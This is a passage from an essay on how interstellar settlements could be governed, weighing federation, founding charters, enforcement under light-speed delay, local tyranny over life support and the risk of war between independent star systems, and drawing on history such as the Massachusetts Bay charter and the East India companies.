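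The same measure counts against a federation of stars. If "weeks" means three weeks, the American example supports federations up to 21 light-days across. That is more than a hundred times the distance from the Sun to Neptune, but only about one seventieth of the distance to Proxima Centauri. In effective distance, a settlement 50 light-years from the capital would be nearly 900 times further away than Georgia was from New Hampshire. Whether his plan could work at that distance depends on what each part of a federal government could still do.

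A legislature needs its members to exchange proposals. If the capital proposes a law in year 0, the settlement receives it in year 50, its votes reach the capital in year 100, and the result gets back in year 150. A single amendment from the settlement would add another century. The settlement could instead keep a delegate in the capital to vote on its behalf, but that delegate would know only what the settlement had wanted fifty years earlier, and voters would learn of the delegate's decisions fifty years late. A common legislature might still revise the founding rules very rarely, but it could not make ordinary law.

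A supreme court 50 light-years away would do no better, since an appeal and its answer would take at least a hundred years. A prisoner who appealed against an unlawful sentence would be dead before the judgment arrived. But federal judges could sit in each star system, as they do in every US state, applying the same founding text and reading one another's decisions as they arrived. Their rulings would diverge, because two courts 50 light-years apart could contradict each other for half a century before either found out. Even so, local courts would protect a prisoner better than a single distant court that kept the law uniform.

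Common defence in the usual sense would fail, because a fleet sent from 50 light years away at half light speed would arrive 150 years after the call for help was sent. Members could still share information, such as designs for defences and warnings about threats. If a hostile fleet left the capital at half light speed, a warning sent the same day would arrive 50 years before it over the same distance. At nine tenths of light speed, the warning would arrive more than five years ahead. Members could also agree in advance on which weapons none of them may build, though a distant capital could not carry out inspections in time to matter.

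Taxation fails because of energy as well as time. Accelerating one kilogram to a tenth of light speed takes about 125 million kilowatt-hours, even with a perfect engine. That is roughly what 12,000 American homes use in a year, and slowing the cargo down at the other end takes more. It would make no sense for a settlement to send goods to a capital, or for a capital to subsidise a settlement. They could send each other only information, such as scientific results or the plans for a machine. The founding rules might instead replace the tax with a duty on each settlement to fund its own courts and defences.

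A federation across 50 light-years could therefore consist of a common text, local institutions that apply it, and a slow exchange of knowledge. Subsidiarity leads to the same result, because a capital that far away could handle almost nothing more effectively than local people could. Distance protects diversity even without a constitution, and it removes many of the ordinary causes of war, though what independent systems might do to one another is a separate question. Of Crawford's criteria, individual rights are the hardest to meet under the delay, because Crawford wanted a power outside the colony to protect people from local rulers, and light lag keeps that power from arriving in time.

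### Terms fixed before departure

A charter suits interstellar distances because settlers take it with them, and everyone on board can know its terms before leaving. *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars* (Ferguson and Haqq-Misra, 2026) reports a proposal by a scholar named Wylie that planners of interplanetary settlements should also write rules and agreements among the interested parties into founding charters before departure.

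They also report a reason for doing so early. Another scholar, Waller, thinks that the first permanent settlements will almost inevitably be authoritarian in practice, because small and isolated groups need a single chain of command to survive. Wójtowicz and Szocik, whom they also cite, consider democracy or rule by technical experts more likely. If Waller is right, a charter needs a rule for when emergency command ends, because otherwise the commander decides whether the emergency is over. The rule could, for example, require elections once the settlement has two independent air supplies and a thousand adults.

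Ferguson and Haqq-Misra want only limited cooperation between settlements on Mars, modelled on two bodies that set common standards without governing their members. Twenty European states founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865, and 22 countries created what became the Universal Postal Union in 1874. Members kept their sovereignty, and today both bodies give each country one vote. Martian settlements would have a strong reason to adopt common standards, because a neighbour cannot rescue a crew whose distress signals it cannot read or whose air hoses don't fit. That reason mostly disappears between stars, where no rescuer could arrive in time. Common standards for messages would still matter, because a settlement that couldn't decode a warning that took fifty years to arrive would have to wait another century for clarification.

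Independence is harder to settle in advance. *Can a Referendum Solve Problems of Shared Sovereignty on Mars?* (Zhu and Haqq-Misra, 2025) recommends that any agency planning a long-term settlement decide beforehand when it would recognise a vote to leave. The paper compares Quebec with Catalonia. Almost 60 per cent of Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty in 1980, and in 1995 it was defeated again by only 1.16 percentage points. Canada then passed a law on the conditions for negotiating secession. In Catalonia, the Spanish government regarded the 2017 independence vote as unconstitutional and sent police to stop it, but local authorities announced 90 per cent support for independence.

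Canada set its conditions for secession only after it had nearly lost the second Quebec referendum. A capital 50 light-years away could not wait that long to set them. A settlement that held a vote and asked whether it counted would wait a hundred years for the answer, and in the meantime two governments might both claim to be the lawful one. A charter can prevent this by stating the required majority, who may vote and who counts the votes, so that the settlement knows its status on the day of the result.

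### What Massachusetts Bay received, and how it lost it

England's colonial charters are the closest historical parallel. In 1629 Charles I granted one to the Massachusetts Bay Company, a group of investors that included many Puritans. It let the company's freemen, or voting members, meet in a General Court, which was both a legislature and a governing council. They could choose a governor, a deputy governor and a body of assistants, and Teaching American History's *Charter of Massachusetts Bay* shows that they had to hold new elections every year. The charter also let the colony make its own laws, so long as they were not "contrarie or repugnant" to the laws of England.

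FRtR's *Charter Of Massachusetts Bay (1629)* explains that the Crown never wrote down its assumption that the Massachusetts Bay Company would keep its management in England. Under the Cambridge Agreement, a group of Puritan members arranged to emigrate and take the company's government with them. According to *Massachusetts Bay, Colonial Charters of (1629, 1691)*, the leaders received authorisation to carry the charter to New England. The trading company's rules thus became the colony's constitution, and the people the Crown had meant to supervise from London were now an ocean away.

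Liberty Fund's *1661* (1998), an edition of an act of the General Court, notes that the charter did not specifically mention Parliament's authority. The colonists took this to mean that Parliament had no power over them. People who live under a charter, far from those who wrote it, will usually be the first to decide what its omissions mean.

The Crown revoked the charter in 1684, after 55 years. History of Massachusetts' *Massachusetts Bay Colony Charter of 1629* lists the grounds: the colonists had kept trading with other countries in breach of the Navigation Acts of 1651 and 1660, run an illegal mint that melted down English coins and struck new ones without the king's image, and passed religious laws that discriminated against Quakers. Replacing the colony's government was harder than revoking its charter. The new royal governor, Edmund Andros, arrived in 1686, and in 1689 the people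 of Boston jailed him. William and Mary then granted the colony a new charter, reproduced in the Colonial Society of Massachusetts' *Charter of the Province of the Massachusetts Bay 1691*, but the Crown kept the power to appoint the governor.

If the same colony had been 50 light-years from London, the Navigation Act of 1651 would have reached Boston in 1701, and for half a century the colonists would have been breaking a law they could not have known about. London would have learned in 1702 about the mint that opened in 1652, and its judgment would have reached Boston in 1752, long after everyone responsible had died. Settlers around another star can never know the home country's current laws, so requiring local laws to agree with them is unworkable. A charter has to refer instead to a fixed text that travels with the ship.

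The power to revoke the charter would disappear as well. The Puritans would have welcomed that, but the Quakers needed someone outside Massachusetts to overrule its government. An interstellar charter can protect people in the Quakers' position only through institutions inside the settlement. Making those institutions effective is a separate problem, as is deciding how later generations could amend terms they never agreed to.

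### Existing law

The Outer Space Treaty already governs part of this, at least on paper. *Sovereignty on Mars* (Haqq-Misra, 2025) counts 115 parties to it, including every country with nuclear capabilities. Article II bans national claims to territory, including claims "by means of use or occupation" (text published by the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs, UNOOSA), so a country would not gain title to a planet even if its citizens lived there for a century.

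Article VIII, which gives a state jurisdiction over what it launches, also preserves ownership, so the owner of a building on Mars keeps it whatever the status of the ground beneath. Haqq-Misra points to the International Space Station, where the laws of different countries apply in different modules. A starship built by several countries could have a similar mix of laws. Article VIII plainly covers the ship and the people who boarded it, but it is much harder to apply to their great-grandchildren, living in a town they built from local rock.

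Article VI of the treaty also makes states responsible for private activities in space and requires them to provide "authorization and continuing supervision". Authorising a starship is easy enough, since the ship has to be built and launched somewhere. Light lag rules out continuing supervision from Earth, so a state could best meet the duty by approving a charter before departure and requiring the ship to carry officials, human or artificial, to supervise on its behalf.

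Crawford calls the treaty "woefully inadequate" for large-scale activity in space, partly because its drafters did not foresee commercial mining or tourism. It also barely covers settlements that become states. Under one reading that Haqq-Misra discusses, the "celestial subjectivity model", outer space is everything beyond one's own home planet. A planet at Proxima would then be home to the people born there, and Article II would not stop them from governing it as their territory. This is only a proposal, but without something like it, the settlers could never lawfully claim the land they lived on.

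### Starting out independent

Jacob Haqq-Misra would give settlers that right from the first day. *The Transformative Value of Liberating Mars* (Haqq-Misra, 2014) proposed freeing Mars from all controlling interests on Earth before any human lands there, and his book *Sovereign Mars* (2022) developed the idea. Settlers would give up their citizenship on Earth and could not represent anyone's interests or acquire wealth there. People on Earth could not trade with Mars, own its land or interfere in its politics, but scientific exchange could continue. Everything settlers brought would belong to Mars permanently, and Earth could demand nothing in return.

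Haqq-Misra wants Mars to be a second, independent experiment in civilisation. He thinks humanity already has the technical means to solve problems such as climate change but lacks the moral insight to use them, and that a society that developed separately might discover values that people on Earth would not think of. *A Model for Economic Freedom on Mars (2024)* describes the restrictions on Earth's influence as a deliberate attempt to make Martian institutions as independent as possible. Others would rather let colonies grow up first and free them afterwards, but Haqq-Misra replies that this would be too late, because Earth's interests would be very hard to remove once established. In the 2025 summary, he calls the model "admittedly idealistic".

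For Mars, Crawford's case for federation is stronger than Haqq-Misra's case for independence. Haqq-Misra imagines a crew from SpaceX, the American rocket company, arriving first and a Chinese crew later, and he leaves the two crews to settle between themselves how to share the land. Hamilton worried about the same situation in the American West, where rival states would have had no "umpire or common judge". Independence also wouldn't protect settlers from their own government if it controlled the air supply. Zhu and Haqq-Misra themselves warn that dependence on life support could create the conditions for tyranny. A federal court within a few light-minutes might help those settlers, but Haqq-Misra's rules would forbid Earth to interfere.

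At 50 light-years, distance would achieve most of what Haqq-Misra's provisions require, without any treaty. Trade in goods would cost too much, and nobody on Earth could collect rent from land there or take back the equipment. His warning about waiting would also apply differently. On Mars, Earth's interests would become established through regular supply ships and continuing investment, but an interstellar settlement would receive nothing after its ship left. Earth's influence would come from whatever the founders had put on board, including the crew's education and the machines' instructions, so anyone who wanted the settlement to be free would have to secure its freedom before launch.

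Haqq-Misra's provisions are therefore a kind of charter themselves, since people on Earth would have to fix them before anyone left. He and Crawford disagree about what such a charter should contain. Haqq-Misra's case for leaving ordinary lawmaking to the settlers is very strong at interstellar distances, because no one else could do it competently. His case is much weaker for basic rights. A rule that children may leave the community that raised them, or that no official may cut off a critic's air, is just as useful when the people who wrote it are far away. A short charter that protected such rights and left the rest to the settlers would keep most of the independence Haqq-Misra wants. It would also keep the part of Crawford's federation that could still work at 50 light-years, provided that someone in the settlement could make its government obey the charter.

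## Preventing exploitation between and within settlements

People can exploit one another even under a good charter. A central government might drain its member settlements by taxing them or making them work for its purposes. Members might cheat each other, or enjoy what the union provides without contributing. A settlement's own rulers might oppress its inhabitants. Distance affects these dangers differently. A capital 50 light-years away would find it hard to plunder a settlement, but the settlement's trading partners would be slow to discover that it had cheated them, and people living under a local tyrant could expect no timely help from outside.

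### A centre strong enough to police its members

The political scientist William Riker set out the basic design problem of federalism in 1964. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo, 2005) restates it as the need to give the centre enough authority to provide common goods and police the members, but not so much that it takes over all public authority. No higher power can hold the parties to this bargain, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that the centre and the members must each do better by keeping it than by breaking it.

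Protecting a federation's members from a powerful centre tends to make it harder to stop them free-riding on one another, and vice versa. *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* (de Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast, 2007) warns that too strong a centre dominates the members, while too weak a centre lets them free-ride until the union falls apart. Under the Articles of Confederation in the 1780s, the American Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax anyone, and the states often paid late or not at all. The Constitution then gave Congress the power to tax. In 1832 South Carolina declared federal tariffs void because it thought they enriched the North at the South's expense.

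*Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast, 1997), an early draft of the model, treats the problem as a repeated game. In each round, every member contributes one unit of resources, shirks or leaves. Each shirker has a probability q of being caught, and the centre fines those caught f units. Shirking leaves a member worse off on average if q × f is greater than 1. If half of the shirkers are caught, for example, the fine has to be more than two units.

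Members also need a way to stop the centre from keeping everything they contribute. Suppose it returns a share x of each contribution as common goods, and each unit it returns is worth θ units to the members because they produce more together than apart. Members will stay only if θx is at least 1. If the centre keeps everything, they leave and it never collects again. The centre will therefore return the share only if x is no more than δ, the value today of one unit received in the next round. Both conditions can hold only if θδ is at least 1.

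Delay makes δ smaller. If the centre can take everything for a hundred years before the members' withdrawal hurts it, and it discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, δ is about 0.37. The members would then have to let the centre keep at least 63 per cent of what they contribute. They would gain from the union only if each unit the centre returned was worth more than 2.7 units to them.

Shipping costs would make physical tribute nearly useless to a distant capital. The capital could still order a settlement to spend half its energy on computations or monuments that only the capital values, but it would need agents there to enforce the order. With those agents present, the settlement would also have more to lose by leaving. De Figueiredo and Weingast find that the centre takes more from members that would lose more by leaving, and their main example of such a loss is the harm from force the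 centre might use against a seceding member. A self-sufficient settlement with no outside enforcers would lose almost nothing by leaving. If it had a garrison loyal to the capital, the soldiers stationed there to defend it could also force it to meet the capital's demands.

In the draft's model, members who design their own union weigh the benefits of a stronger centre against the greater difficulty of leaving. When the centre designs the union, leaving is harder and the centre keeps more for itself. An interstellar settlement will usually be in the weaker position, because its founders decide how strong the centre's agents will be before the settlement exists.

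A written constitution helps prevent exploitation by defining when members should resist. Without one, members may define plunder differently, and the centre can exploit them one at a time. De Figueiredo describes a federal constitution as a coordinating device that lets members agree in advance on what will trigger their resistance. A clear trigger is even more useful when members cannot confer. If a charter allowed the common government at most a tenth of any settlement's power supply, every settlement would recognise a violation without asking the others. They still could not respond together, because a member 10 light-years from the violation would hear about it 80 years before a member 90 light-years away.

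### How delay weakens retaliation

Settlements can also police each other without a centre, by refusing to deal with cheaters. Suppose two settlements exchange scientific research, which is one of the few things worth sending between stars. One of them starts sending invented results and saves g a year by skipping the real work. When its partner finds out, it stops sending research for good, and the cheater loses cooperation worth c a year. Let T be the number of years before that loss begins, and r the yearly rate at which the cheater discounts the future. In present value, the cheater gains

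g(1 − e^(−rT))/r

and loses

c·e^(−rT)/r.

Cheating does not pay when the loss is at least as large as the gain. Multiplying both by r·e^(rT) and rearranging gives e^(rT) ≤ 1 + c/g, so the condition is

T ≤ ln(1 + c/g)/r.

If the lost cooperation is worth twice the gain from cheating (c = 2g) and r is 1 per cent, T can be at most about 110 years. The false results take years to reach the victim, and honest research the victim sent before they arrived keeps reaching the cheater for the same length of time. T in years is therefore twice the distance in light-years, so the partners must be within about 55 light-years of each other. If r is 0.01 per cent, the maximum distance rises to about 5,500 light-years.

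The table shows how large c must be, as a multiple of g, to deter cheating at different distances.

| Distance | Cheater feels the loss after | c/g needed if r is 1% | c/g needed if r is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light-years | 8.4 years | 0.09 | 0.0008 |
| 50 light-years | 100 years | 1.7 | 0.01 |
| 500 light-years | 1,000 years | 22,000 | 0.1 |
| 5,000 light-years | 10,000 years | More than 10^43 | 1.7 |

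This calculation is illustrative, because nobody can measure g, c or r for societies that do not exist. It assumes that all three stay constant, that the victim recognises the fraud as soon as it arrives, and that the victim then ends the exchange for good, even if resuming it would benefit both sides. It also assumes that the cheater cannot use its early gains to become so rich that it no longer needs a partner. Relaxing any of the last three assumptions shortens the safe distance. Other settlements might lengthen it by also refusing to deal with a known cheater, since that would raise c.

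The discount rate has to cover both impatience and the yearly chance that the partnership will end for some other reason, such as a war or a new government that does not care about old agreements. A rate of 0.01 per cent allows for one such break every 10,000 years on average, and no human state has lasted that long. For societies like ours, the 55-light-year limit is therefore more realistic than the 5,500-light-year one, and even 55 may be too high.

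Cooperation is harder in larger groups because each member bears the full burden of its own contribution but shares the benefit with everyone else. Suppose every unit contributed to a common project produces 1.5 units of benefit, spread evenly among the members. If we apply the formula to the model of decentralised cooperation in the 1997 draft, with r at 1 per cent, three members can keep the project going when punishment takes up to 69 years to arrive. The limit falls to 51 years for six members and about 40 for a very large group.

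Short punishments would also fail. *On the Effectiveness of Punishments in a Repeated Epidemic Dissemination Game* (2013) studies networks whose members are supposed to pass on messages for each other. It finds that punishments by different members should overlap for at least about as long as the longest delay in detecting cheats. If every settlement boycotted a cheater for 20 years after hearing the news, a partner 10 light-years away would finish its boycott 70 years before one 100 light-years away began, so the cheater would never face both at once.

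Extreme patience removes the problem in theory. *Games with Delays. A Frankenstein Approach* (2015), which builds on work by Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, extends results from games with prompt information to games where signals arrive late. It measures success in ways that ignore any finite period at the start of play, so a century of profitable cheating counts for nothing. Similarly, the formula allows any finite delay as r approaches zero. An immortal mind that is certain its partner will survive might be this patient, but no government so far has been.

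Real partners would also misjudge who had cheated. An honest settlement might send bad results because of a faulty instrument, and a dishonest one might hide its fraud among real errors. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) shows that cooperation can survive imperfect information if players use statistical tests that limit both false alarms and missed cheats. These tests are more reliable with more evidence, but collecting it takes time. If a settlement needed 30 years of data before accusing its partner, the 55-light-year limit in the first example would fall to 40.

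### A trade between Earth and Andromeda

Some agreements can be carried out without shipping goods or even exchanging information, so they seem well suited to great distances. In an example from Forethought, Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy make a moral trade, in which each does something the other considers good. Earl agrees to spend some of his resources on hedonium, hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, because Andy values it. In return, Andy agrees to run digital copies of Earl.

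Andy could take the hedonium and never run the copies. The news would take 2 million years to reach Earl, who would have kept his side of the bargain all that time. Even if Earl then stopped at once, he could not recover the resources he had used. He would also have trouble knowing that Andy had cheated, because Andy's computers would probably look the same from space whether they were running copies of Earl or something else.

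The delay here is 2 million years rather than 4 million because Andy wants the hedonium to exist, whether or not he hears about it, so he loses it as soon as Earl stops making it. With c = 2g, the formula requires r to be below about 0.00005 per cent a year. Even if Andy were perfectly patient, he would have to believe that the arrangement had less than about a one in 1.8 million chance each year of ending for any other reason.

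Reputation would help only slowly. Forethought points out that news of Andy's cheating might take even longer to reach all his other possible partners than to reach Earl, so he could go on cheating them after Earl had stopped cooperating. Waiting for proof would not be an easy way to avoid the risk either. If Earl refused to start until he saw Andy's computers running, he would wait at least 2 million years, and Andy would have the same reason to wait for him.

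The example is extreme, but its verification problem would exist at 5 light-years too. Moral trades between neighbouring stars could survive the delay if the partners valued the future enough, but only if each could check what the other's machines were doing. Forethought would have an artificial guardian in each system do the checking. The same essay describes a similar problem with public goods such as scientific research or defence against aliens, because every system would prefer to let the others provide them.

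### Rulers who control the air

Retaliation between settlements does not protect people from exploitation by their own government. Charles Cockell thinks this danger will be greater in space than on Earth, and his *Liberty and the Limits to the Extraterrestrial State* (2009) identifies oxygen production as the clearest case. An official in a sealed habitat might only need to close a valve to cut off people's air, whereas a ruler who wants to starve a town on Earth has to surround it and stop people from leaving.

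*An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* predicts that the lethal environment of space will require stricter safety rules than even polar bases have, and will make people unusually dependent on one another. That dependence gives whoever runs the air, water and power a means of control. Cockell (2015), in *Extraterrestrial Liberty*, adds that managers could treat survival as a war against the environment, which would give them an excuse for central command. They might even claim to be protecting people's freedom by restricting it. He also thinks repression does not need a dictator, because pressure from neighbours can be enough.

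Cockell's *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny* (2010) argues that the vast scale of space encourages social isolation and economic self-sufficiency, and that both favour tyranny. A settlement around another star would be more isolated and more self-sufficient than any place on Earth.

In *Charles S. Cockell's "Interplanetary Liberty"*, a short piece about his book, Cockell (2022) argues that central power is both inevitable and useful where anarchy would quickly kill everyone. The book draws on evidence from Israeli kibbutzim and Scottish islands to examine how close-knit communities balance organisation and liberty. These communities show that people who depend on each other can feel strong pressure to conform. They are weaker evidence that such dependence leads to tyranny, since kibbutzim have governed themselves democratically for generations. But settlers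 in a sealed habitat around another star, unlike unhappy kibbutz members, may have nowhere else to go.

His remedies, which he calls freedom engineering, would remove the points from which one group could control everyone else. In Space Settlement Progress' interview *Freedom Engineering in Space*, he recommends many separate oxygen plants, several companies able to carry people away, and less monitoring of the habitat by camera and microphone. Records of oxygen production and its funding would be public. Residents chosen by lot would attend meetings about air and water and publish reports, and safety officials might serve limited terms. The 2015 chapter adds plenty of spacesuits that are easy to put on, so that nobody needs permission to go outside.

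Many of these measures would cost little extra, because engineers already want backup systems in case of accidents. Haqq-Misra also treats resilient life support as a requirement for any plan for space. But safety and freedom sometimes conflict. A camera installed to detect cracks in a wall can also record who visits whom. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration had standard lists of factors to include in hazard analyses (Ground Based Space Matters, *Freedom Engineering*, 2021). Cockell's proposal would add liberty to such a list, so a designer would have to ask who could misuse a valve as well as whether it might break.

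Competition may not arise by itself. Cockell admits that nobody knows whether making oxygen will be profitable, and says that if it isn't, settlers will still have to prevent a monopoly within the public supply. Even ten plants owned by ten cooperatives would give little protection if they all bought their filters from one workshop. In the interview, Cockell concedes that some critical systems will have no backup and that a determined despot with enough support can still take over. He aims to make tyranny depend on many safeguards failing at once. That aim is reasonable, but no one has tested any of these designs in a community that could not call for outside help.

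### The distant agents of the East India companies

A union could send officials to protect the inhabitants or enforce its agreements, but it would then have to control the officials. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the agent knows more than the principal who gives the orders and has interests of their own. The English East India Company faced an unusually difficult version because its ships and trading posts in Asia were six to eight months from London, and years could pass before it punished anyone for misconduct.

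*Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (Erikson and Bearman, 2006) uses records of 4,572 East India Company voyages between 1601 and 1833 to study the captains' conduct. Many captains who were supposed to collect their cargo and come home instead used the company's ships to trade between Asian ports for their own profit. The company made its employees swear oaths and post bonds, which they would forfeit if they broke the rules. Edward Barlow, a first mate in 1682, complained about both requirements and left it to his colleagues' consciences whether they had kept their oaths. He later became a private trader.

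The short-term cost was high, since fees for returning leased ships late probably consumed up to 36 per cent of profits in some seasons. The threat of later punishment may also have meant little to people who did not expect to live long, as mortality ran at 15 to 20 per cent per sailing season. If we treat a season as a year, use that death rate as the discount rate and set c = 2g, the formula implies that punishment had to arrive within about five to seven years.

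Giving agents something valuable to lose worked better. Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, finds that the company's contracts with its employees worked because it let them use company resources to trade for themselves and threatened them with dismissal. Salaries and bonds posted before employment did little. In the formula, private trade raised c, because a dismissed employee lost access to it. Erikson and Bearman also conclude that the captains' disobedience helped the company in the long run by linking markets that had been separate.

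The Dutch East India Company put its Asian business under a single headquarters at Batavia, now Jakarta, to supervise its agents more closely. According to Erikson and Bearman, officials there protected their existing income, failed to pursue direct trade with China, and siphoned off profits. But Wezel and Ruef (2017), in *Agents with Principles*, examined the records of more than half a million of the company's seafarers and found that monitoring reduced desertion when the company kept private trade subordinate to its own hierarchy, while social bonds worked better when it gave private trade priority.

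Neither company shows how to protect the people being governed. The English arrangement gave employees a reason to serve London's commercial interests but little reason to treat the people of India fairly. After the company began to acquire territory there in 1757, some employees collected extortionate land taxes, and Adam Smith condemned the "fraud and abuse" in its affairs. An interstellar government that used similar rewards might get governors who are loyal to it but treat settlers badly.

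### Leaving and self-sufficiency

A settlement's right to leave, as distinct from a person's, limits what the central government can take, since a government that plunders its members will lose them. The right works only if the settlement can survive alone and no outside force can stop it from leaving. It also lets members use up common benefits and leave before contributing. A charter could require a departing settlement to finish duties it had already accepted, but someone in the settlement would have to enforce this after the common government had lost its authority there.

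A person's right to leave requires a vehicle, a destination and a government there willing to accept newcomers. The nearest star to the Sun is 42 years away at a tenth of light speed, so most adults who left for a neighbouring star might die on the way or spend most of their remaining lives travelling. A practical right to leave therefore depends on several independent habitats around the same star. A founder who wanted to protect this right would build three towns with separate governments and air supplies before building one large city. The right would still fail if the towns agreed to return each other's dissidents, or if one company owned every shuttle.

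Digital minds might be able to leave a settlement as a signal, which would take far less energy than sending a body. But they would depend on a receiver at the destination and on whoever controlled the transmitter. A hostile government could refuse to send them, or keep a copy under its control after they left.

Self-sufficiency protects a settlement from a distant capital, but it also gives the settlement less reason to care what outsiders think of its government, which is why Cockell's warning about autarky matters. The solution is to spread productive capacity within the settlement too, so that each district can make its own air, food and spare parts, and a ruler cannot cut off supplies to all of them from one place.

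Small producers would lose some efficiency and would need enough skilled people to run every plant. A founding crew of a hundred might not be able to staff five separate life-support systems, so they might need to start with one central plant and a charter requiring them to build others as the population grew. The early managers would have a motive to delay, so the charter should tie the requirement to a number that everyone can count, such as one new independent plant for every 200 residents.

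### Inspection and escrow

Inspectors need access to the facts and a local court that can act on their reports, since a distant capital could not reply in time. Inspectors who depend on the governor for air have a reason to be lenient, so they would need their own life support and a budget that the government could not cut.

The opposite danger is that the inspectors become the new rulers. The headquarters at Batavia was created to control agents but developed interests of its own. Choosing some inspectors by lot, as Cockell suggests for oxygen meetings, would make it harder for one group to take control of inspections. Residents chosen this way may not understand complicated machinery, but they could work with trained engineers and publish the raw measurements so that other residents could check their conclusions.

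Escrow shortens the delay before punishment. Each party deposits something valuable with a third party, who returns it if the depositor keeps the agreement and otherwise gives it to the victim. Between stars, the deposit has to be held near the party that might cheat, because forfeiting a distant deposit that it couldn't use anyway would be no real loss. If a settlement gains g a year by cheating, and a local trustee can detect this and seize the deposit within a year, a deposit worth slightly more than g is enough to deter it.

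If the trustee had to wait for a decision from 50 light-years away, the cheater could profit for a hundred years first. If the deposit earned nothing in the meantime and losing it were the only penalty, then at a discount rate of 1 per cent it would need to be worth about 172 years of gains to deter cheating, an amount few settlements could set aside.

Local escrow needs a trustee who is independent of the local government and strong enough to refuse it. Otherwise the government can seize the deposit when it breaks the agreement. The deposit also has to keep its value, so stored fuel might work better than local money. The English company's experience shows that a bond does little if it is small compared with the profits from cheating, or if nobody can prove misconduct. Hejeebu's result suggests that a continuing benefit the trustee could cut off, such as access to a shared power plant, might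 deter cheating better than a single payment made in advance.

Compensating the victim would still be hard. If a settlement 50 light-years away sent false research, its trustee could confiscate a store of fuel but could not practically ship it to the victim. The trustee could instead spend the fuel on something the victim wanted done in that system, such as doing the research honestly. Escrow would therefore suit moral trades and agreements about information better than agreements about goods.

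### Commitments that a distant partner can verify

A settlement could avoid some of these delays by proving in advance what it will do. Digital signatures would help with part of this by showing who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but they can't show that the message is true. Andy could send Earl a signed report falsely claiming that he was running all the promised copies.

If software made a settlement's decisions, its partners could inspect that software before the ship left. Each side might also keep a copy of the other's program and run it to predict how the other would respond to a new situation. For example, a settlement considering a costly joint experiment could use its copy to predict, the same day, whether its partner would contribute.

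The prediction would be reliable only if the program that the settlement's partners had seen was still in control. The settlement might change the program after departure, or let it sign messages while people made the real decisions. Even if the program stayed in control, it could diverge from its copy as it learned from new events. Preventing it from learning would keep the two alike, but it would then face unfamiliar problems with outdated judgement. The settlement would also need hardware that its own rulers could not alter, which would make any mistake in the program harder to correct.

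These drawbacks are easier to accept for a narrow promise than for a whole government. For instance, the promise might only prevent the settlement's largest launch system from sending armed craft towards a partner. The partner could check the controls and their seals before departure and wouldn't need to predict the settlement's politics for the next thousand years. But if the settlers could build a second launcher without those controls, the promise would again depend on someone inside the star system watching what they built.

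## What independent star systems could do to one another

Because agreements are hard to enforce between stars, settlements might choose galactic anarchy, with no common authority. The danger would depend on how much harm a system could do to its neighbours and its own people.

### The appeal of independence

Light lag does not hinder independence, because nobody has to wait a century for a vote or a judgment from another system. A thousand systems could each try a different constitution and send the others the results. A settlement 50 light-years from a successful experiment could copy it 50 years later without asking permission.

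If star systems are independent, a group that hates its government could also leave for an empty star or a system that welcomes newcomers. The voyage may take longer than an ordinary lifetime, so this would mostly benefit the emigrants' descendants, or digital minds that do not age.

Most importantly, no single failure of government could ruin every system at once. Suppose each system has a 10 per cent chance per century of collapsing from a local disaster such as a plague or a civil war. The chance that two systems both collapse in the same century is 1 per cent, and for six systems it is one in a million. Any survivors could resettle the rest. This protection works only if the disasters are unconnected and stay where they start.

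### Torres and Ćirković on perpetual war

In 2018 the philosopher Phil Torres, who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, argued that a galaxy of independent societies would be a catastrophe and that humanity should put off colonising space for as long as possible. The argument draws on Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who thought that people without a common ruler live in a state of war even when nobody is fighting, because they can never rely on their neighbours to stay peaceful. It runs roughly as follows:

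1. Settlers in different places will diverge into many species with different minds, religions and politics.
2. They will struggle to understand or trust each other.
3. They will have extremely destructive weapons.
4. Light lag will prevent any government from keeping the peace between them.
5. They will therefore live in constant fear and often go to war.

Mistrust can endanger even peaceful neighbours. An essay in Nautilus explains this "security dilemma" with two people who arm themselves for protection. One starts carrying a knife, the other sees a threat and buys a gun, and both end up in more danger than before. If a government saw a suspicious machine under construction 50 light-years away and asked for an explanation, it would wait a century for an answer, and the machine would probably be finished long before then.

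Torres had already made a similar argument about Earth in *Could the Maxipok rule have catastrophic consequences?* (philosophytorres, 2017), claiming that only a superintelligent singleton could prevent a constant war of all against all there.

Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, accepts that settlers will diverge but denies that this leads to war. He argues that natural selection produced aggression, the defence of territory and favouritism towards relatives, and that a civilisation that designs its own descendants would leave these traits behind. Hobbes's account of human motives would then no longer apply.

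This is the weakest part of his reply. Uncertainty is enough to create a security dilemma, even if no one is aggressive. Ćirković also undermines the point later in the same paper, when he argues that a civilisation devoted to making spaceships would defeat one devoted to making paperclips and leave more descendants. If so, selection still operates among civilisations that are no longer biological, and it favours those that expand and win conflicts.

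His objection to Torres's remedy is better. If diversity leads to war, he says, then diversity on Earth is even more dangerous, because enemies there can easily reach each other. The argument would justify suppressing differences everywhere, and he blames the worst atrocities, from religious wars to the Holocaust, on attempts to impose uniformity. Torres could reply that such attempts happen only where people differ. But they also require someone powerful enough to impose a single way of life on others, which is harder across great distances.

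Ćirković adds that staying at home would not protect humanity if other intelligent species exist. Any of them could settle the galaxy instead, and if Torres is right about war, Earth would be an easy target. The argument is weaker if humanity is alone, but nobody knows whether it is.

### Would attacking another star system pay?

Much of the disagreement depends on military technology. Ćirković thinks defenders of a planetary system would have an advantage of several orders of magnitude in reconnaissance, supply and concentrating their forces. He argues that plunder would make little sense, because desperate defenders could destroy everything of value except the star, while billions of undefended stars could be taken without a fight. Fanatics might still want to spread a creed by force, but he expects them to find that broadcasting it takes far fewer resources.

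The most detailed analysis of such a war concerns whole galaxies. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises the AI researcher Beren Millidge's study of a war between two neighbouring galaxies, each controlled by a civilisation that has reached the limits of technology. Millidge considers three weapons:

- **Lasers** powered by huge numbers of stars might deliver 10^35 watts to a target the size of a planet. At that power, it would take about a thousandth of a second to supply the energy needed to blow Earth apart. The beam gives no warning, because nothing can arrive before it, but it cannot change course after firing.
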